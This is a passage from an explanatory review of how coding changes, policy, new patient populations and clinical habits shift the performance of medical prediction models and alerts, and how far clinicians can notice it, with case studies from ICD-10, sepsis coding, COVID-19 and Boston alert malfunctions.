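New codes can also make a working model look broken. Laboratories use a formula to estimate from a blood test how well the kidneys filter blood, and an estimate below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories serving an insurer's members in Pennsylvania and New Jersey replaced the MDRD formula with a newer one, CKD-EPI. Results from the two formulas had different codes.

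In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) trained models to predict whether a patient would have a low result in the next three months, treating each of six codes as a separate outcome. If a 2017 model correctly predicted a low result in 2018 but the laboratory recorded it under the new formula's code, the evaluation counted the prediction as wrong. When the researchers merged the six codes into one outcome, its frequency stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% each year, and the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on the 2018 patients.

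A hospital that monitored such a model automatically would have received a false alarm, because the statistics would have shown a sudden loss of accuracy. A kidney specialist or a laboratory manager could have explained that the formula had changed. A clinician's knowledge is useful in this case even though the clinician noticed nothing wrong with the model.

The kidney test was one of 242 outcomes that Ji and colleagues examined, covering diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results. They made 1,010 comparisons between 2015 and 2020, each between a model trained on the previous year's data and one trained on the current year's. The older model was noticeably worse in 98 comparisons (9.7%). Of these, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care. Of the 36 from earlier years, 32 concerned laboratory results, and the researchers trace some of these to changes in recording.

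### The new diagnosis codes of October 2015

American doctors and hospitals put ICD codes on insurance claims, and insurers, health agencies and researchers use them to set payments, compare hospitals and count cases of disease. In a clinic, a doctor typically enters a few words and picks a diagnosis from a menu, and the software attaches the code. After a hospital stay, professional coders usually read the notes and assign the codes. Developers of prediction models like the codes because they summarize a patient's medical history in a form a computer can use directly.

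In October 2015, the United States switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM (CM stands for "clinical modification", the American version). Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, found that 99.8% of the diagnoses on insurance claims that month already had ICD-10 codes.

ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes don't match neatly, which makes it hard to keep an old model running by translating the new codes back into old ones. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only about 5% of ICD-9 codes correspond one-to-one to an ICD-10 code. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, cite a count in which 27% of diagnosis codes had convoluted mappings and 3% had none.

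Some ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes differ only in detail, which a translator can discard. Translation is harder when the new codes divide up medicine differently. The ICD-9 codes for pregnancy recorded whether a woman was still pregnant, giving birth or past the birth. ICD-10 dropped this distinction and added the week of pregnancy. ICD-10 also has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which could appear as two separate codes in ICD-9.

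Models and statistical analyses rarely use the tens of thousands of codes individually. Software called a grouper sorts them into a few hundred categories, such as "heart attack". Ellis and colleagues tested whether three widely used groupers gave consistent results before and after the transition. They used claims from 2010 to 2017 for privately insured Americans under 65, covering more than 18 million people in every month. (Finlayson and colleagues call these people adults, but the group included children.) For each category, they calculated the share of people with a diagnosis in it each month and looked for a sudden change in October 2015.

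The first grouper, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses to adjust payments between insurers, had sudden changes of at least 20% in 20 of its 127 categories. The second, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), had such changes in 46 of 282, so the share was about one in six for both. None of the 19 broad chapters of the third system, from the World Health Organization, changed by as much as 20%, which suggests that the population's health and general habits of recording diagnoses were steady.

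In the HHS results, the category for diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92%, from about 28 people per 10,000 to 53, while the category for diabetes without complications fell by 19%, from 117 to 94. The sum of the two rose only from 144 to 147, although a person can count in both. Most of the newly "complicated" patients had apparently moved from one category to the other, and the researchers' review of individual codes supports this. For example, the combined code for diabetes with low blood sugar now put a patient in the category with complications.

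Heart attacks rose by 131% in the HHS categories but barely changed in the AHRQ ones. This is because the HHS grouper began in 2015 to count a common type, heart attacks without a particular change on the electrocardiogram (non-STEMI), which the AHRQ grouper had always counted. The number of heart attacks in a model's inputs would therefore have more than doubled if it used HHS categories, but stayed about the same if it used AHRQ categories for the same patients and claims.

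This is concept shift. A model that learned the risk of complicated diabetes from old data will tend to overestimate the risk of patients in that category if the category now also includes milder cases. The shift can also be gradual. Ellis and colleagues found that doctors and coders rarely used some of the new codes in 2015 and 2016 and used them more regularly in 2017, so a hospital that checked its models in November 2015 could have missed part of the change.

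Clinicians can cause such a shift without knowing it. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* reports that the transition had little effect on seven of eight categories of mental illness. In the eighth, psychotic disorders other than schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder, the rate of recorded diagnoses fell, and the researchers consider the fall spurious. They conclude that the way the software connects search terms to codes can influence clinicians' choice of codes enough to change how common a disease appears. A psychiatrist could type the same words as before for the same kind of patient and end up with a different code.

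### Prediction models across the transition

Finlayson and colleagues cite Ellis's study to support the claim that a model built on ICD-9 codes may be inaccurate in a hospital that uses ICD-10. The study makes the claim plausible, but Ellis and colleagues counted diagnoses and did not run a prediction model. Studies that did run one have had mixed results.

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on insurance claims up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke in people with coronary artery disease, then tested it month by month. They had converted all the ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 with the government's official tables and kept only the first three characters, which removes most of the detail that ICD-10 added. The AUC still fell, slowly at first and then rapidly from October to December 2015.

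The timing of the drop fits the switch to ICD-10, but the new codes can't easily explain its abruptness by themselves. The network's input was each patient's whole earlier record, and in the fall of 2015 these records still consisted almost entirely of converted ICD-9 codes. Something else about the patients or outcomes in those months may have contributed.

Lee and colleagues also showed why a hospital can't simply retrain its model right after a transition. A network trained only on three months of data from the new period had an AUC of 0.58 for predicting heart failure a year ahead, not much better than guessing. Adding the older records, with more weight on those that resembled the new ones, raised the AUC to 0.66. A hospital may therefore go through a period when its old model no longer fits and it has too little new data to train another.

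The best evidence on the other side comes from suicide prevention. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (Walker, Shortreed and colleagues, 2021) tested models that estimate the risk of a suicide attempt in the 90 days after a visit for mental health care. The original data came from visits to seven American health systems up to June 2015. The researchers applied the unchanged models to 6.4 million visits to the same systems after the change to ICD-10. For visits to mental health specialists, the AUC was 0.862, compared with 0.851 in the original test.

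The models stayed accurate even though the recorded diagnoses had changed considerably. For example, the share of specialist visits by patients with a personality disorder diagnosis in the previous five years had risen from 6% to 16%. Walker and colleagues didn't test why the models stayed accurate. One likely reason is that the models also used prescriptions, questionnaire answers and earlier suicide attempts. Another is that the diagnoses were grouped into broad categories, which a change of codes probably affects less than narrow ones.

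Calibration did worsen for the patients at highest risk. For roughly the top 0.5% of specialist visits by score, the average predicted risk was 17.4%, and an attempt followed 12.0% of the time. A psychiatrist with 20 such patients would expect three or four attempts based on the model and see two or three, a difference too small for anyone to detect the error.

ICD-10 codes are not inherently worse for prediction than ICD-9 codes. *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* (2006) fitted separate models to ICD-9 and ICD-10 data to predict death after a heart attack, and both sets of models had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.83. The danger is in running a model built on ICD-9 codes on ICD-10 data. Finlayson and colleagues therefore advise retraining any model whose data the hospital cannot map directly from the previous format.

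How much damage a change of codes does therefore seems to depend on the model. Models that rely on diagnosis codes alone are probably more vulnerable than those that also use prescriptions or test results. A clinician can't tell from a score which kind of model produced it.

### Sepsis and the rules for coding it

The meaning of a code can also change while the code set stays the same. Gohil, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of Policies on the Rise in Sepsis Incidence, 2000–2010*, examined 31 million adult hospital stays in California, all from the ICD-9 period. Stays with a sepsis diagnosis rose from 21.1 per 1,000 in 2000 to 59.9 in 2010, while the state's hospital admission rate hardly changed.

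Two policy changes coincided with faster growth in sepsis rates. In October 2003, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the insurance program for older Americans, issued guidance on using some new sepsis codes, and the rate immediately jumped by about four severe cases and one milder case per 1,000 stays. In October 2007, Medicare began to tie its hospital payments more closely to the severity of illness. The rate did not jump immediately, but severe cases already present on admission began rising by 0.14 per 1,000 stays each month, up from 0.09.

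In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues link the rise to payment and say it happened effectively overnight. But the figures they quote, such as a 2.8-fold increase in severe sepsis, cover the whole decade, and the one sudden jump followed the coding guidance. This matters for detection because a gradual change is harder to notice.

Gohil and colleagues think that much of the rise in sepsis came from hospitals giving that diagnosis to patients who would previously have had another one. Pneumonia fell from 3.7% to 2.7% of main diagnoses, while sepsis rose from 1.1% to 4.0%. They don't think this was necessarily an attempt to earn more money, since doctors were also learning to document illness more precisely. They also don't think the policies explain the whole rise, because campaigns at the time promoted earlier recognition of sepsis.

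The death rate among patients with a sepsis diagnosis fell over the same years, as one would expect if the additional patients were less ill. Suppose 21 patients in 1,000 have the diagnosis at first, and 30% of them die. Hospitals then start to give it to another 39, of whom 10% die. The death rate among all 60 is 17%, although no patient's risk of dying has changed. A model that learned to associate the sepsis code with a 30% risk of death would now overestimate the risk for the group as a whole.

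If developers defined sepsis by 2002 diagnosis codes, their model learned to find the patients hospitals coded as having sepsis at that time. By 2010, it might seem to miss many cases, even if it still detected patients like those just as well.

Payment rules can affect other records in the same way. Ji and colleagues found that in 2019 the share of patients with congestive heart failure who had a consultation in hospital over the next three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, while the share among all patients fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. They attribute this to Medicare no longer paying for such consultations. Patients with heart failure are often old enough for Medicare, so the change affected them most, and heart failure became a much weaker predictor of a consultation.

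### What the staff could have noticed

Staff in American hospitals knew about the change to ICD-10 in 2015 because the date was public and the menus in their software had changed. A doctor who reported the change would have told the IT department nothing new. To judge how the change affected models, the department needed to know which models took diagnosis codes as inputs, which grouper they used and how it treated the new codes. Few doctors would have known any of this.

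The effects were hard to see from the bedside because a doctor who treated diabetes in September and October 2015 saw the same people with the same complications. The near-doubling of recorded complicated diabetes appeared only in monthly counts of codes across a large population. At 53 people per 10,000, a family doctor with 2,000 patients would have had about 11 in that category in a given month instead of six, and would have had no reason to count them.

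The same was largely true of sepsis. Doctors who attended documentation training knew they were supposed to record the diagnosis more carefully. But the change took years, and each diagnosis could be reasonable even as patients diagnosed with sepsis became less ill on average.

Ellis, Gohil, Nestor, Lee, Ji and Walker all worked from stored data, so they could not record what doctors noticed at the time. These shifts seem to have been nearly invisible, because the evidence for them came from monthly rates and from tests on thousands of patients. Some clinicians may still have seen odd scores in late 2015 and said so.

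Clinicians are better placed to notice small, local changes. A ward might replace a typed note about a patient's mobility with a menu of four options, or the hospital might move the smoking question from the admission form to another form. The IT department may consider such changes cosmetic, and only the nurses who fill in the form know that they now enter something different. A nurse can report the change without seeing the model's scores, though somebody else still has to check whether a model uses the field.

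A vendor can also retrain the model or move the alert threshold, and the effect can look just like a fault in the data. Suppose the vendor retrains the invented lactate model on newer patients, and the weight on lactate falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The patient with a lactate of 5 now scores 27%, and the alert disappears, as it did when the field was empty. The new score may be more accurate than the old one, if 27% of today's patients with that lactate deteriorate. The nurse sees only that a patient who would have triggered an alert last month doesn't trigger one now.

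In Scotland, new software on the mammography machines raised the share of women whom the cancer-detection program would have recalled, and a new version of the program could have done the same. A radiologist who noticed such a rise would not know whether to call the program's vendor or the machines' manufacturer. A technician can check whether the program has changed by running last month's stored inputs through the current version. If the scores differ from last month's, the program has changed, and if they are the same, the next thing to check is the inputs. This works only if the hospital has kept the inputs and scores, ideally with the program's version number.

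## New patients, diseases and ways of practicing

The letter's argument should be strongest for changes in patients and practice, because clinicians meet every new patient in person and often make the changes in treatment and testing themselves, whereas they may never hear about a software upgrade. But noticing that the patients have changed is easier than noticing that a model now works poorly for them. In most of the examples that Finlayson and colleagues cite, it took researchers with large datasets to discover the poor performance.

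### A merger or a new clinic

When an urban hospital acquires rural family practices, its wards start to receive different patients. Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to report patients unlike those their service usually sees, so that the committee can check whether anyone has tested the model on such people. The committee will already know about the acquisition, but ward doctors can tell it which patients are arriving.

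The effect on a model is harder to see. *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data* (Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that predicted whether rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, would be under control at a patient's next visit. It used the patient's earlier disease activity scores, blood tests and drugs. The network had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.91 at the San Francisco university clinic where the researchers developed it. The AUC was 0.74 at the clinic of a local safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. Each test included fewer than 120 patients, but the 95% confidence intervals (0.86 to 0.96 and 0.65 to 0.83) don't overlap.

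Doctors at the safety-net clinic could have named several relevant differences between their patients and the university's before seeing any predictions. Their patients typically had 180 days between disease activity scores, compared with 100 at the university, and 29% had received biologics, a more expensive class of drugs, compared with 63%. The longer gaps may have mattered because the network relied mainly on earlier activity scores and divided each record into 120-day periods, which would often have contained no score. Norgeot and colleagues did not test which difference caused the lower AUC.

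These doctors would have had little chance of noticing the lower AUC, because they had never used the network at the other clinic and to them it was simply a mediocre model. Replacing it with one trained on their own patients would have made the predictions worse. When Norgeot and colleagues trained such a model on the 125 patients available, its AUC was 0.62.

Radiologists in Vietnam were in a better position to notice a shift. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (2022) describes a system that marks chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number, was 0.83 in development and 0.65 at Phu Tho General Hospital. Part of the drop probably came from prevalence, since 48% of the training images were abnormal but only 28% of the hospital's were. If sensitivity and PPV were both 83% at first, the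 lower prevalence alone would reduce the F1 score to about 0.74. But many of the abnormal images the system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images. A radiologist who reads every image anyway could notice that the system keeps missing broken ribs and describe the fault precisely enough for a developer to act on it.

A doctor who notices that patients differ between two hospitals can't tell from that alone which hospital's model will do worse at the other. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied models that predict death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A model trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones, where its AUC for patients aged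 65 or older fell by 0.05.

A model can also become less accurate for one group of patients than for another. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed models that predicted death, pneumonia and readmission after surgery, trained on 2013 data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Over the next ten years, the gaps in performance between racial groups and between men and women changed. Updating the models sometimes closed these gaps and sometimes widened them. A surgeon has almost no way to notice such changes, because that requires comparing error rates across groups, and one surgeon sees far fewer cases than the 1.7 million operations in the study.

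### When fewer of the patients are sick

After Angelina Jolie announced that she carried a gene that greatly increases the risk of breast cancer, many more women referred themselves for genetic testing. Finlayson and colleagues use this as an example of a sudden change in patients' behavior. A clinic in this position can see that it has more patients, and may reasonably suspect that a smaller share of them have the condition it is looking for.

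The table shows three clinics that use the invented model described earlier, which detects 80% of patients with a condition and raises a false alert for 10% of those without it. At first, 10% of patients at each clinic have the condition.

| What happens | Patients | With the condition | Alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition becomes rarer | 1,000, as before | 100, then 30 | 170, then 121 | 47%, then 20% |
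| Healthy people join the same sick patients | 300, then 1,000 | 30, as before | 51, then 121 | 47%, then 20% |
| The condition becomes more common | 1,000, as before | 100, then 300 | 170, then 310 | 47%, then 77% |

At the first clinic, the share of alerts that are correct (the PPV) more than halves. The number of alerts also falls by 29%, so a nurse who went by the number alone might think the model had improved. At the second clinic, the PPV falls just as far, but the number of alerts more than doubles. At the third, the number of alerts nearly doubles and the PPV rises. A change in the number of alerts therefore doesn't show whether they have become more or less reliable. Nurses learn more by finding out what happened to the patients who triggered the alerts, although one nurse may see too few of these patients to be sure.

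Even the PPV can mislead about how good a model is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. In their data, 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH's. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to be moved. The software that labeled these images also counted an X-ray as showing pneumonia when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

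A network trained only on NIH images ranked patients slightly worse at Mount Sinai, with an AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.75 at the NIH. The researchers set its threshold separately for each hospital to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 40% of the patients it flagged had pneumonia, but so did 34% of all patients there. At the NIH, only 1.5% of the flagged patients had pneumonia. A doctor who had worked at both hospitals and judged the network by its alerts would have wrongly thought it far better at Mount Sinai.

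Finlayson and colleagues cite a different result from this study. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana, where about 1% of patients had pneumonia. However, the AUC was also lower at each of the original hospitals separately, at 0.81 for Mount Sinai and 0.73 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because the network could recognize which hospital an image came from, and predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.86. This doesn't help a radiologist whose patients all come from one hospital, so nobody at any of the three would have seen the network perform at 0.93 and then noticed a drop to 0.82.

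Zech and colleagues also showed that a network that relies on which hospital an X-ray came from can perform worse at a new hospital. They assembled training sets from 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients and varied only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When 5% of the patients at each had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.74 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.73 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had it, the AUC rose to 0.90 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.64 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Still, the network with the highest AUC in its developers' tests had the lowest AUC in Indiana, and doctors receiving it at a new hospital would have had no earlier experience to compare it with.

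### COVID-19 and the sepsis alert in Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large American vendor of record software, scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of developing sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital had it alert staff at a score of 6. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the hospital's clinical AI governing committee made this decision.

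Nurses had noticed the problem first. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee and co-authored the letter, says that nurses reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". He says that their reports led to the pause, and that this was the main reason for later studying the scores. The case matches the letter's ideal, since front-line staff noticed and reported a change, and a committee with the power to act did so within weeks.

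Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later confirmed that alerts had increased. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, they collected the model's scores from Michigan and three other health systems and lined them up by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of inpatients with an alert |
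|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%, so the number of alerts per inpatient rose to about 2.2 times its earlier level. A nurse with five patients would have gone from getting about one alert every two days to one a day.

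The nurses may have had an advantage over someone watching the total number of alerts, because a nurse who cares for a fixed number of patients experiences the rate per patient, which rose sooner and further. One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise, but the total was slightly lower than before. The total did not leave its earlier range of 863 to 983 until the following week.

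Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether the alerts became less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, and it is plausible, since many patients now had a fever because of a virus. But Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can also explain the higher share of patients with alerts.

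We can estimate roughly how much the cancellations alone could have raised the share of patients with alerts. The number of inpatients fell by 3,525. If none of these missing patients would have triggered an alert, the 953 daily alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, and the share would have risen from 9% to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those before the pandemic, or whose data resembled those of sepsis patients. Many were probably very sick. Wong and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care. The PPV could have risen along with the number of alerts, as at the third invented clinic.

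The nurses correctly detected a change in the model's output and an unmanageable workload, but nobody has shown that they detected a loss of accuracy. The pause may have been sensible whether or not accuracy had fallen. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly around bacterial infections.

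Later studies of the same model show why its accuracy is hard to predict from the kind of patients it serves. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares its performance at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people. An influx of such patients could therefore raise the PPV, because more of them have sepsis, or lower it, because more of those without sepsis look as if they have it.

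Michigan eventually turned the alerts back on, and in late 2024 replaced the model with an updated version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version at four health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own past patients. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV was 13% at Michigan, where 5.9% of patients had sepsis, and 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where only 2.2% did. The difference in prevalence alone would have given MetroHealth the lower PPV, but the model falsely flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's. A nurse who moved from Cleveland to Ann Arbor might well think the model had broken, even though it was performing as usual for Michigan.

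Staff can also notice problems that the usual statistics miss. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023) tested models that predict death after surgery, which happened to about 1% of patients at the hospital studied. During the pandemic, the AUC of one type of model barely changed, but the balance between sensitivity and PPV became much worse. When deaths are this rare, a small increase in the share of survivors flagged hardly affects the AUC but can add many false alerts. The first wave included relatively few operations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In such a case, surgeons following up alerts could have noticed a problem that a committee watching only the AUC would have missed.

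### Heart-risk scores and statins

Doctors know when they start to prescribe a new drug. If the drug prevents heart attacks, a model built on earlier patients will overestimate the risk of those who take it. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. They cite a study that found a loss of calibration in heart-risk predictions in England. They attribute the loss mainly to statins, but the study ruled out statins as the main cause.

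Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, used the records of 3.9 million people in England who had no cardiovascular disease and took no statins when follow-up began. They built a model with the same inputs as QRISK3, a later version of the calculator that did well in the British comparison. They fitted it to people who entered the study before 2010 and used it to predict the five-year risk of those who entered later.

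The model overestimated the later group's risk because cardiovascular disease had become less common among people with the same recorded risk factors. When the researchers added the date of entry as an input, the average prediction fell from 1.28% to 0.83% for women and from 1.91% to 1.27% for men, and the predictions matched the outcomes much better.

Some of these people started taking statins during the five years, which could have caused the decline. The researchers therefore estimated what everyone's risk would have been without statins. They weighted patients differently so that starting a statin no longer depended on how a patient's recorded health had changed since entering the study. With this adjustment, adding the date still lowered the average prediction by 33% for both sexes, compared with unadjusted reductions of 36% for women and 33% for men.

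Statins made so little difference because only 1% to 2% of the patients started one each year, and the drug lowered their risk by 20% to 30%. Even if 10% of people at average risk had taken statins for the whole five years, the group's risk would have fallen by roughly 3% at most. The cause of the rest of the decline is unknown. Pate and colleagues suggest looking at other drugs, such as those for high blood pressure, and at changes in lifestyle and in how doctors record disease.

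As with NICE Framingham, a family doctor could hardly have noticed the error, let alone its cause. Among 1,000 women like those in the later group, the old model would predict about 13 cases of cardiovascular disease in five years, but about eight would occur. Treatment makes the error even harder to see. A doctor who prescribes statins to the patients with the highest scores and then sees few heart attacks among them can reasonably credit the drug.

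The consequences for treatment could still be large. In an earlier study, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), Pate and colleagues looked at people whose predicted risk was at least 10%, the level at which English guidelines recommend statins. Accounting for the decline over time would have moved 62% of the women and 51% of the men below that threshold, or almost 4 million people across England. Pate and colleagues advise against changing practice until others have confirmed the trend in different data.

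### The hour of a blood test

Doctors order tests when they are worried, so the record of a test reflects their judgment as well as the patient's blood. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the timing of tests with their results in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They used one type of test at a time, together with age, sex and race, to predict whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Finlayson and colleagues give this figure as up to 86%, but 86% is the share of tests for which having the test at all was associated with survival.

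Of the patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 a.m., 85% survived for three years, compared with 91% of those whose count was abnormally high at 4 p.m. The normal result was the worse sign because doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night for someone who is doing well.

A model can learn this pattern and predict well as long as doctors keep the same habits. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital have blood taken at 4 a.m. because a doctor is worried, and 15 of them die. The hospital then moves the routine morning blood draw from 7 a.m. to 4 a.m. so that results are ready for rounds. This adds 900 stable patients, of whom 18 die. No patient has become more or less sick, and every result in the chart is correct, but the death rate among patients tested at 4 a.m. is now 33 in 1,000, or 3.3%. A model that relied on the hour alone would still predict 15% for all of them.

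The ward staff know about the new schedule because they draw the blood. They would probably also notice its effect on such a model, since the scores of 900 stable patients would jump on the same day. A doctor who compared the dates might guess the cause.

The opposite change is easier to miss. If doctors stop ordering a test for patients they are worried about, a model that treated the order as a warning sign will give those patients lower scores, and some alerts will never appear. At one of the Toronto hospitals, the numbers of BNP tests (for strain on the heart) and D-dimer tests (for possible blood clots) fell. Doctors may have ordered fewer, or the laboratory may have replaced them with other tests. Subasri and colleagues detected both changes with statistical tests and found that the mortality model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases had fallen by 0.12.

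Two other hospitals in the study switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests, and this caused no detectable shift. The model had 91 inputs, so one new test may not have mattered much, and a model that relied more on troponin could have fared worse. A drop in D-dimer testing is harder for doctors to notice than a new troponin test, because the laboratory has to tell them about the new test but nobody has to announce the drop. Each doctor knows only their own orders, and the person most likely to notice the overall drop is a laboratory manager who has never seen the model's scores.

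## Which faults clinicians have reported: evidence from broken alerts

Apart from the nurses' reports in Michigan, there is little record of what clinicians have noticed about prediction models. Hospitals have better records for rule-based alerts, an older kind of software that displays a message when a patient's data meet conditions written by a person. These alerts are not trained on past patients' data, but they use the same record fields and codes as prediction models, so many of the same upstream changes can break them. Hospitals log each time an alert appears, so researchers can often work out when one broke and how long it took anyone to notice.

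### Four faults at a Boston hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four faults in the outpatient record system of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written the software itself, so the researchers could read its code, interview its developers and count how often each alert appeared each day.

One of the alerts concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often makes the thyroid gland underactive. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). The rule was roughly this:

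Remind the doctor if the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year AND has had no TSH result in the past year.

In November 2009, amiodarone's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the reminder rule. Patients who were already taking the drug still had code 40 in their records, so their doctors kept getting reminders. Only patients who started later had the new code, and no reminder was due for them until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect at first. Reminders then slowly became rarer as some of the earlier patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.

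The fault lasted until February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients while Adam Wright was demonstrating it for a comparison of record systems. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

The researchers then graphed the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. They noticed that a reminder to order lead tests for two-year-olds had dwindled in 2009, stopped, and abruptly resumed in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing, and similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued. The hospital's change log recorded no edits to the rule, so the researchers had old backup tapes restored. The tapes showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, on the child's gender and smoking status. Nobody had specified which values should count, so the conditions were never true and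 the reminder never appeared.

Whoever removed the two conditions in 2011 did not record why. A pediatrician may have complained, but if so, more than two years passed before the complaint was made or took effect.

The other two faults produced too many alerts. In one case, a software upgrade included a code cleanup that was not supposed to change anything, but it made reminders of all kinds appear for the wrong patients. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed many suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests, many of them duplicates. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within days.

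The fourth alert recommended an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin, which prevents blood clots, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After a server restart, the service stopped recognizing any of them, so the alert appeared for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin. Users began reporting the error almost immediately, but the teams responsible took nearly three weeks to find and fix the cause.

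| Reminder | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Missing or excess alerts | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 39 months | 9,774 missing | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions by mistake | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers, from a graph |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 excess | Many users, immediately |
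| Antiplatelet drug for coronary artery disease | A drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 excess | Users, almost immediately |

To estimate these numbers, Wright, Hickman and colleagues fitted a simple model to the days before and after each fault:

expected alerts on a given day = a + b × date + c × weekend,

where "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days. The date term allows for the gradual growth in alerts over the years, and the weekend term for the quieter clinics. They used the model to predict how many alerts would have appeared during the fault and compared this with the actual number. For the amiodarone reminder, the prediction was 33,293 and the actual number was 23,519. The estimates assume that the number of alerts would otherwise have kept growing in a straight line. They also count alerts and not patients, and the same reminder can appear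 several times for one patient.

The lead reminder was missing about 208 times a day, yet there is no record that anyone reported it. The amiodarone fault was even harder to notice. If all the missing reminders fell in the 27 months after the first year, about 12 a day were missing across the hospital's clinics, while many other patients' reminders still appeared. A missing reminder also looks the same as one that isn't needed, because the alert is not supposed to appear for patients who have had the test.

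The researchers say they found the two excess-alert faults by examining the daily counts, even though users had reported both at the time. A probable explanation is that few people had heard about the reports. Wright, Hickman and colleagues were surprised to learn that users often knew about faults that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

### The same mistake with opposite effects

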